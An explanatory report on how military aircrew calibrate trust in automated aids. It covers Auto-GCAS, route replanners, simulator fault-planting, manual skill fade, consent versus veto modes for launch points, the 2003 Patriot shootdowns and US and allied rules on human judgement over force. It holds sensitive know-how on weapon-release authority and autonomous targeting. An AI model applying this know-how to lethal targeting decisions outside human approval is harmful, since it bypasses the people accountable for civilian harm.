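The experiment doesn't establish that delayed feedback caused the mistakes. A running score was on the screen throughout, and no comparison group got immediate feedback on each decision. Having two advisers may have been confusing enough to cause the mistakes by itself. Parakh and Feigh also inferred what players blamed from what the players changed, and a player might delay an attack for other reasons.

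### A system whose results pilots can see

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) gives pilots much clearer feedback. It takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, levels the wings, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot. An unnecessary pull-up is obvious at once, and a pilot saved by a necessary one can describe what happened. The US Air Force introduced the system into its fleet in September 2014. Lachance (2015) reported in *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* that by February 2015 it had been credited with saving an F-16 in Syria.

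Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots who knew the system well. The pilots trusted it mainly because it avoided false alarms. To achieve this, the developers had asked pilots to fly towards terrain and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The engineers learned from these flights how late a recovery had to start for pilots not to find it a nuisance. The time between that moment and the last possible moment to start a recovery is the "nuisance budget". For example, if pilots accept any recovery that starts in the last two seconds, the system has two seconds in which to start one.

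Developers of a replanner could use the method to measure how much better a new route has to be before pilots think it is worth an interruption.

The test pilots also trusted Auto-GCAS because they had seen it work reliably and because its pull-up was the one they had learned in training. Two arrows on the head-up display move toward each other as a pull-up approaches, which helped the pilots anticipate it. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots could use the arrows to fly closer to the ground than they otherwise would.

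Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed operational F-16 pilots during the first year of a longer study. They concluded that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately. Its record of saving lives increased pilots' trust, but they kept a healthy scepticism. Pilots also tended to attribute faults to hardware, which helped preserve their trust in the system as a whole. That is reasonable if the hardware was at fault, but crews who blamed hardware for a replanner's bad routes would miss a flaw in its logic. The interviews also suggested that the arrows could change how pilots fly.

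In a survey of 142 operational fighter pilots, only about 12% had experienced an activation of the system, so most must have formed their opinions from other evidence. When researchers interviewed 166 F-16 and F-22 pilots about a related system that prevents mid-air collisions, they noticed that a video of one successful test raised pilots' trust almost immediately. They recommended showing failures as well, because a pilot who has seen only successes may trust a new system too much.

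Instructors could do the same with a replanner's recorded routes, but the two systems are only partly comparable. Missile batteries, unlike the ground, move and may be missing from the map. Auto-GCAS also has one manoeuvre and a clear test of success, while a crew choosing a route must weigh danger against time and fuel. Visible faults are also easier to repair. According to Air Force Reserve Command, testers try out fixes for Auto-GCAS problems found in the field. Crews would probably report few problems with a replanner that sent them on needlessly long detours, because every detour would seem to have worked.

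### How trust changes during a flight

Even with visible results, a pilot's willingness to leave software in control can change from minute to minute. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examined about 200 hours of tests in which software taxied, took off, flew and landed a two-seat light aircraft in Canada. Two pilots and three engineers reviewed recordings from 2021 to 2023 and rated how much they had trusted the software and how much trust the situation had required. A pilot takes over when the situation requires more trust than the pilot has in the software. On a scale from 0 to 1, for example, trust of 0.6 would be enough in cruise if cruise required 0.4, but too little for a landing that required 0.8.

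Pilots needed little trust in the software during taxiing, although they sometimes grew impatient with its gentle driving and took over. They needed more trust during take-off, when the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengaged the software, and the most during landing. In cruise, the crew slowly came to trust the software as they watched it hold its path more precisely than the pilot could.

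Pilots trusted the software less after a sudden nose-down movement just after lift-off, even when the movement was safe. In tests that deliberately rocked the aircraft, they tolerated larger motions when flying it themselves than when the software flew it, although they knew the software had finer control. Crews could similarly lose trust in a sound route that looks odd.

Pilots' trust in autopilots grew in cruise, where they could see how accurately the software followed its path. But an autopilot can follow a dangerous route just as accurately. With route replanning, a crew might come to trust the planner's choices because the aircraft flies them smoothly.

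The trust ratings are weak evidence because the crew made them afterwards, partly from signs such as when the pilot had disengaged the software. Using low trust to explain the disengagement is therefore rather circular. Also, five of the seven authors worked for Ribbit, which makes the software.

Pilots have to divide their attention as well as adjust their trust. In an experiment reported in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), pilots worked on other combat tasks during live aerial manoeuvres while autonomous agents appeared to fly the aircraft. A new system helped them balance these tasks against monitoring the autonomy. With it, their task performance and trust rose and their workload fell.

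A trust rating can't show, though, whether such a system would make pilots look at the threat map when a proposed route is doubtful. The experiment also recorded where pilots looked. Instructors could use similar recordings after a simulator mission to show a crew when they accepted a route without looking at the warning receiver.

### Planting faults in the simulator

In a simulator, instructors know where every missile site is, so they can tell a crew immediately whether a rejected route was safe. Donnot, Hauret and colleagues used this advantage to test a working route replanner, PathOptim, in a French trial published in 2022 as *Make automation G.R.E.A.T (again)*. They asked four Mirage 2000 pilots to cross hostile territory, bomb a target on time and return. PathOptim uses genetic fuzzy trees, like Thales's Tactical Mission Planner, and one of the researchers worked for Thales. PathOptim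 offered the pilots a green route that avoided missile sites as far as possible, a red route that was as fast as possible, and an amber compromise.

Missile sites appeared and disappeared during the mission. The experimenters also added soldiers with rocket launchers, a threat that PathOptim could not take into account. The experimenters had told the pilots about PathOptim's limitations beforehand.

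They then counted each response as trust if the pilot used PathOptim when it could help, and as undertrust if the pilot ignored it or refused its routes. A response counted as overtrust if the pilot failed to update a route that needed updating, or asked for a new route in response to the soldiers. All four pilots hit the target and survived, but the share of responses that counted as trust ranged from 33% to 82%. A test that recorded only mission success would not have shown this difference.

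The percentages are rough because each pilot had only six to thirteen scored events, so a single response could change a pilot's result by 8 to 17 percentage points. The method also measures reliance more than belief, since a pilot loses little by asking for a useless route if he then ignores it.

Roth and colleagues recommend testing cockpit aids in realistic scenarios that include difficult and unusual cases, with several complementary measures. For a replanner, the scenarios could include these faults, along with some sound routes that look wrong:

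| What the instructors plant | What the crew could notice | The mistake to look for |
|---|---|---|
| A missile site far from its reported position | The warning receiver detects the radar in another direction | Accepting the route |
| An old report of a mobile battery | The time of the last sighting | Treating the position as current |
| A lost data link | No new threat updates | Treating a quiet map as a safe one |
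| A sound route that turns towards a threat | A ridge that hides the aircraft | Rejecting the route |

The age of the threat data should vary in training. Crews who always train with data of the same age can learn to apply one fixed correction without learning to read the time on the display. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* reports an experiment on flying near hazardous weather in which every radar image was exactly 15 minutes old, and lists this as a limitation.

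Some of the faults that instructors plant should be impossible to detect from the cockpit. Instructors should score these separately from faults the crew could have noticed but missed, because they show the limits of the equipment rather than the crew. Instructors can also freeze the simulation, as in SAGAT, and ask the crew which threat report the route depends on, since a crew may reject a bad route for an irrelevant reason.

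Crews need separate scores for wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting routes. Otherwise, a crew who reject every route will look excellent at catching bad ones, even though they also reject all the good ones. Both scores should also be split by whether the threat data was good or poor.

Five planted faults are too few to score a crew reliably. A crew that accepts 30% of bad routes in the long run still has about a one in six chance of rejecting all five. With 20 bad routes, the chance of rejecting them all falls below one in a thousand. But if only 5% of proposals are bad, as might be true in service, a crew would have to judge about 400 proposals to meet 20 bad ones.

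Planting more faults saves training time, but crews who train with 40% bad routes may learn to check everything, and then waste seconds in combat checking a replanner that is nearly always right. Instructors could use many faults while teaching the warning signs, tell crews that the share of bad routes is unrealistically high, and later test a large number of crews with a realistic share. They would need to repeat some of this training and testing after a major software update, since the planner's weaknesses may have changed.

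Pilots who have a bad experience with one automated system in training may still trust others. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (February 2024) describes research in which fighter pilots worked with both reliable and unreliable drones. The unreliable drone raised their workload, but the researchers found no evidence that it damaged the pilots' opinion of the other drones. Learning when to trust a single replanner is probably harder, because the same software produces both the good routes and the bad ones.

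### Keeping the ability to plan by hand

Crews need some planning skill of their own, to take over when the software fails and to notice when its figures look wrong. An experiment with students at an American university tested whether this skill fades when software does the planning. The students learned to calculate headings, speeds, distances and fuel with a pilot's circular slide rule. They then took five tests, two weeks apart, and everyone used the slide rule in the first and last. In the three middle tests, one group kept using the slide rule, a second alternated between software and the slide rule, and a third used only software. Forty-six students completed all five tests.

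| Group | Time since last planning by hand | Correct in first test | Correct in last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always by hand | 2 weeks | 70% | 50% |
| Alternating | 4 weeks | 83% | 47% |
| Software in between | 8 weeks | 77% | 37% |

The group that had relied on software lost 40 percentage points, or between two and three more mistakes on a six-question test. That was twice the loss of the group that always worked by hand. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but the alternating group did not differ significantly from either. The software group also rated the last test more demanding than the first, with average NASA-TLX scores of 5.7 and 4.4 out of 20, respectively.

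No group went the eight weeks without planning, so the experiment can't show whether using the software harmed the skill or the students forgot it. Either way, using the software did not replace practice by hand. The group that always worked by hand also got worse between the first two tests, then stayed about level. The experimenters gave no feedback after the tests, which may be why repeated practice brought no improvement.

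These were beginners doing slide-rule arithmetic, so experienced aircrew might lose their skills more slowly. Combat crews also need only to recognise an implausible result, not to match the software's calculations. The same researchers interviewed six experienced pilots, who preferred to leave the exact calculations to software and check the results against their own rough estimates.

Crews could practise this in the simulator by estimating a detour's delay and fuel use before the replanner displays its figures. A crew who can roughly estimate the 100-second delay in the first example will notice if the display shows 10 seconds.

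## Who decides when the machine proposes both the route and the launch point?

Some automated planners can propose a new launch point along with a new route. A crew who can judge the route may still lack the authority to accept the whole plan. A new route mainly puts the crew's lives at risk, but a new launch point can change what the weapon hits, where it comes from and who is nearby when it lands.

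The division isn't perfect, since a detour can also cross a border or another aircraft's altitude. But it limits where the earlier accept-or-check calculation applies, because that calculation counted only the crew's survival. The calculation can justify taking a detour without checking it, but not releasing a weapon from a new place without checking who else might be harmed.

### What a new launch point may reopen

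In a hypothetical example, a commander has approved an attack on a weapons store from the south. A village lies 600 metres west of the store, and a weapon that flew too far would land in empty fields to the north. After a threat update, the replanner proposes a launch point to the east, from which a weapon that flew too far would head towards the village. The target and the weapon are the same, but the commander's estimate of civilian harm no longer applies.

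A change in timing can have the same effect. If the commander approved the attack for 05:50 because workers arrive at 06:00, a detour that delays it to 06:05 means the attack happens after they arrive.

A new launch point can reopen four kinds of approval:

| Approval | What may have changed |
|---|---|
| Target identity | The crew may no longer be able to see the target well enough to confirm it |
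| Airspace | The weapon may cross another aircraft's path or a closed area |
| Civilian harm | Different people may be beside or beyond the target |
| Rules of engagement, the orders on when forces may attack | The release may fall outside the place or time that the orders allow |

International law supports the same conclusion. Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, and to call off an attack if they learn it would cause excessive civilian harm. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts similar duties.

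Few of these facts appear in a threat map. A planner that weighs only threat exposure, time and fuel ignores whether a new launch point is closer to a village. Designers could give the software the limits that the commander approved, such as an area for the launch point, a range of directions and a time window. The display could then mark each launch point as "within approved limits" or "needs new approval". A shift of 500 metres along the same approach would probably not need new approval, while the move from south to east would.

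### Veto mode with four drones

Designers could put a new launch point under either consent mode or veto mode. A 2005 MIT experiment, *Mitigation of human supervisory control wait times through automation strategies*, tested veto mode. Twelve people, most of them US Air Force officers or officer cadets, each supervised four simulated drones attacking a list of targets. Three people used each of four levels of automation. The lowest level showed the schedule as a table, the next showed it as a timeline, and the third also highlighted busy periods and suggested delaying some attacks. At these three levels, the operator had to arm and fire every weapon. At the highest level, the software armed and fired weapons by itself, but first showed a countdown of up to 30 seconds in which the operator could veto the action.

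Everyone completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 changes of plan and one with 13. The veto group had the highest average score and left the drones waiting for attention the least. They were also better at noticing what was happening on the map, but no better at predicting what would happen next. In the busier session, their scores were significantly higher than those of the group with suggested delays, but not significantly higher than those of the other two groups.

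The drawback concerned targets that intelligence staff had removed from the list during the mission. The operators had to stop the drones from attacking these targets, and across all four groups they failed eight times. The group at the lowest level of automation, who worked from the table, made the most errors. The study's summary describes such errors as destroying a "friendly target" and says the veto group made more of them. This is true only in comparison with the two middle groups, and the researchers attribute that difference to complacency about firing. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and with three people in each group they could easily be due to chance.

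The results therefore don't show that veto mode causes wrong attacks, or that firing by hand prevents them. Time pressure had a clearer effect. Seven of the eight errors came in the busier session, which had about 36 opportunities for error, and one came in the quieter session, which had about 24.

Operators in the veto group correctly stopped an attack 13 times, but used the veto button for only five of these. In the other eight, they removed the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps but dealt with the problem earlier. A crew might similarly do better to correct a launch point when the replanner first proposes it than to wait for the final countdown before release.

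The researchers did not test consent mode, in which software prepares an action and carries it out once a person agrees, because they considered it too similar to the levels they tested. The experiment therefore can't show how consent mode compares with those levels, which is the most important comparison for a launch point.

### When nobody answers

The two modes differ most when the crew are too busy to respond. Suppose a replanner makes 100 proposals, of which 90 are good, and the crew fail to answer 20 of them in time. On average, 18 of those 20 are good and 2 are bad. All 20 lapse in consent mode but go ahead in veto mode.

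If the proposals are routes, veto mode can be safer. With the survival chances from the earlier accept-or-check example, the crew's average chance of survival over the 20 unanswered proposals is 0.925 in veto mode. It is 0.80 in consent mode, because an unanswered proposal leaves them on the old route.

If they are launch points, consent mode delays or cancels 18 sound attacks, while veto mode releases two weapons from the wrong place. Crews can often repeat a missed attack, but they can't recall a bomb. People can also die because of a missed attack, for instance when ground troops are waiting for support, so consent isn't always the better choice. Still, the people a wrong release would harm usually have no way to object, which is a good reason to require someone's consent on their behalf.

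A replanner could use a different mode for each part of the same plan. It could turn the aircraft away from a missile site unless the crew object, but keep the weapon locked until they approve the new launch point. The display would have to make this difference clear, because a crew who press "accept" to get out of danger may not realise that they have also approved an attack. Separate buttons for the route and the launch point would prevent this mistake.

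### Setting the machine's authority before take-off

Britain's Cognitive Cockpit project let pilots decide in advance how much authority to give the software for each task. Taylor, Brown and Dickson, in *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, describe its six levels:

| Level | What the software may do |
|---|---|
| 0, commanded | Nothing, because the pilot does the task |
| 1, at call | Advise if the pilot asks |
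| 2, advisory | Advise without being asked |
| 3, in support | Advise, and act if the pilot agrees (consent mode) |
| 4, direct support | Act unless the pilot objects (veto mode) |
| 5, automatic | Act alone, though the pilot can interrupt |

Pilots could also agree to rules for changing a level in flight. For example, the software might release decoys automatically at first but lose some of that authority once fewer than 30% of the decoys remained.

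The project's demonstration in March 2001 used a mission meant to be too hard for a pilot without help. Two pop-up missile batteries fired at the aircraft as it flew home from an attack, and a near miss caused a fuel leak. The software had considerable authority over jamming and decoys, where a second's delay could be fatal, but it could only advise on rerouting. It calculated two routes to another airfield and recommended one, and the pilot asked for details of both before choosing.

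This arrangement lets people make part of the decision when they are not in a hurry. A pilot on the ground can consider whether a decoy should wait for permission, and a commander can do the same for a launch point. But the pilot has to remember the settings. In one version of the mission, the software inferred that the pilot was under stress and changed its authority over five functions. It announced each change when it estimated that he had little attention to spare, and he had to ask for the reason.

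Taylor and colleagues also proposed that, if the pilot became incapacitated, the software could replan and act unless the pilot revoked its decision. An unconscious pilot cannot veto anything, but the rule could still save the pilot's life. That reason doesn't apply to launch points, because an unconscious pilot doesn't need to release a weapon.

One test pilot flew the demonstration repeatedly, and the paper does not compare the results with those from a cockpit that lacked the system. The demonstration shows that pilots can set authority task by task, but not that this improves decisions. Because the mission began after the attack, it also did not test approval of a launch point.

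### The Patriot shootdowns

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot air defence system had to judge the system's classifications in combat. In March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In both cases, the system had misclassified the aircraft as a missile.

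The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that, in the first mistake, the Patriot's computer classified the descending Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The computer identified such missiles partly by their flight path, using criteria that were very broad because they covered many types from around the world. The battery sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself but received no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The symbol on the screen indicated a missile heading straight for the battery, and the crew fired in self-defence.

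The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The board found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they believed a missile was about to hit them, so waiting seemed dangerous. Their training had focused on recognising threats in general, not on spotting false alarms. The battery also lacked its own communications equipment, so it contacted headquarters through another unit.

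The crew therefore consented, but nearly everything they knew came from the system they were supposed to check. Looking at the same symbol for longer would not have helped unless it changed. Aircrew would be in a similar position if the display showed only that a new launch point was "valid".

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators had been trained to trust the software. It recommended giving them more involvement and control. It also noted that Patriot units had engaged nine ballistic missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Even if the system had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms for nine real attacks.

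The comparison with a strike aircraft is limited because battery crews may have to fire to survive, while aircrew can usually hold their fire and still turn away from the threat. Aircrew can therefore refuse a doubtful launch point more easily, provided that refusing it does not also cancel the detour.

### What the rules require

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. Choosing a launch point is part of deciding how and where.

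The directive sorts weapons mainly by who selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets without further human action. The original 2012 directive already used this definition, as FAS, a research organisation, reported at the time. A semi-autonomous system attacks only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may help to find and rank targets or decide when to fire.

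The directive covers crewed armed aircraft as well as drones. On a plain reading, a replanner that only proposes a route is a navigation aid and falls largely outside the directive, as does the data tool that US special operations aircraft used over Iran in 2026. A planner that also proposes a launch point for a target people have already chosen looks more like part of a semi-autonomous weapon system. It would then have to meet the directive's design and testing requirements, but usually wouldn't need the review by senior officials that most autonomous weapons need. If the planner could switch to a different target and attack it without human approval, it would become part of an autonomous weapon system.

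Under the directive, software that released a weapon unless the crew objected could still count as semi-autonomous if the crew had selected the target, so the directive's main distinction is not between consent and veto. It requires systems to keep an attack within the time and area that commanders and operators intended, or else to stop or ask for more input. This could oblige a planner to ask before using a launch point outside approved limits, but the directive doesn't specify how much time a person must have to answer.

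These rules may be changing. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, to review it every year. One aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary in a letter how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited human judgement over the use of force. The update was due by 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it, and the last version known to be in force is from January 2023. A Senate panel has also approved rules on military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026),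 but its approval does not make them law.

The update could change whether a planner that only makes recommendations counts as part of a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that links finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system in its own right. A launch-point planner might then fall under the directive even if it ran on a computer on the ground. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours tightening the existing definitions, because people often confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

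Allied policies also focus on decisions to attack. Britain's 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Hurault, Jarry and colleagues (2026) note in *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* that French doctrine leaves decisions to use lethal force to people. Neither policy clearly settles whether moving a launch point for an approved target is a new decision to attack.

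### Does approval keep people in charge?

Requiring approval has advantages even when the crew have little time. It gives a named person the power to refuse, and nothing happens if that person is too busy to answer. Crews also know things the planner does not, such as a radio report of refugees on a nearby road. And their approval is only the last of several. If people have already chosen the target, weapon and permitted launch area without hurrying, the crew need only check whether anything important has changed, which may take a few seconds.

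Critics reply that a person can't exercise judgement without time and information. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) describes a hearing in Washington where critics warned that AI-assisted targeting could outpace people's ability to check it. On this view, approval may even make matters worse, because the crew become responsible for a decision they had no real chance to judge.

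The experiment by Hurault and colleagues gives the critics some support. Forty French military aircrew flew a simulated fighter at low altitude while drones proposed targets. Each proposal included a picture and a statement of where the target lay relative to a landmark. The crew had ten seconds to decide whether the statement was correct, and half of the statements were wrong. At first, participants got about half of their decisions wrong on average, as they would have by guessing, so their approval provided no protection against wrong statements.

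Eighteen of the participants practised the task at a desk for 45 minutes. The next day, their error rate was 25%, compared with 43% for those who had not practised, and they answered about a second faster. The participants were young, averaging 24 years old, and the task was narrower than confirming a real target. Even so, the result suggests that ten seconds can be enough for a useful check if crews have practised that particular check.

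A crew with a 25% error rate can reject far more sound launch points than unsound ones when most proposals are right. Suppose 95 of 100 proposed launch points are sound, and the crew misjudges a quarter of both the sound and the unsound ones. The crew would stop about four of the five unsound releases, but also reject about 24 sound ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how easily the crew can ask someone else or try again.

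The disagreement is therefore partly about conditions that designers and commanders can control. Approval is more than a formality if the crew have information that doesn't come from the planner, enough time to use it, and a way to refuse the launch point while keeping the safer route. When one of these is missing, the crew can hold the weapon or pass the decision to someone with more time. A distant commander may have more time but a poorer view of the target, and the radio link may fail.

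Written rules don't guarantee these conditions. In October 2026, a congressional watchdog reported that Pentagon AI projects don't always follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). An air force could test its approval process by planting unsound launch points in simulator missions, as instructors can with routes. If crews approved the unsound points as often as the sound ones, the air force would know to give crews more time, better information or more practice.
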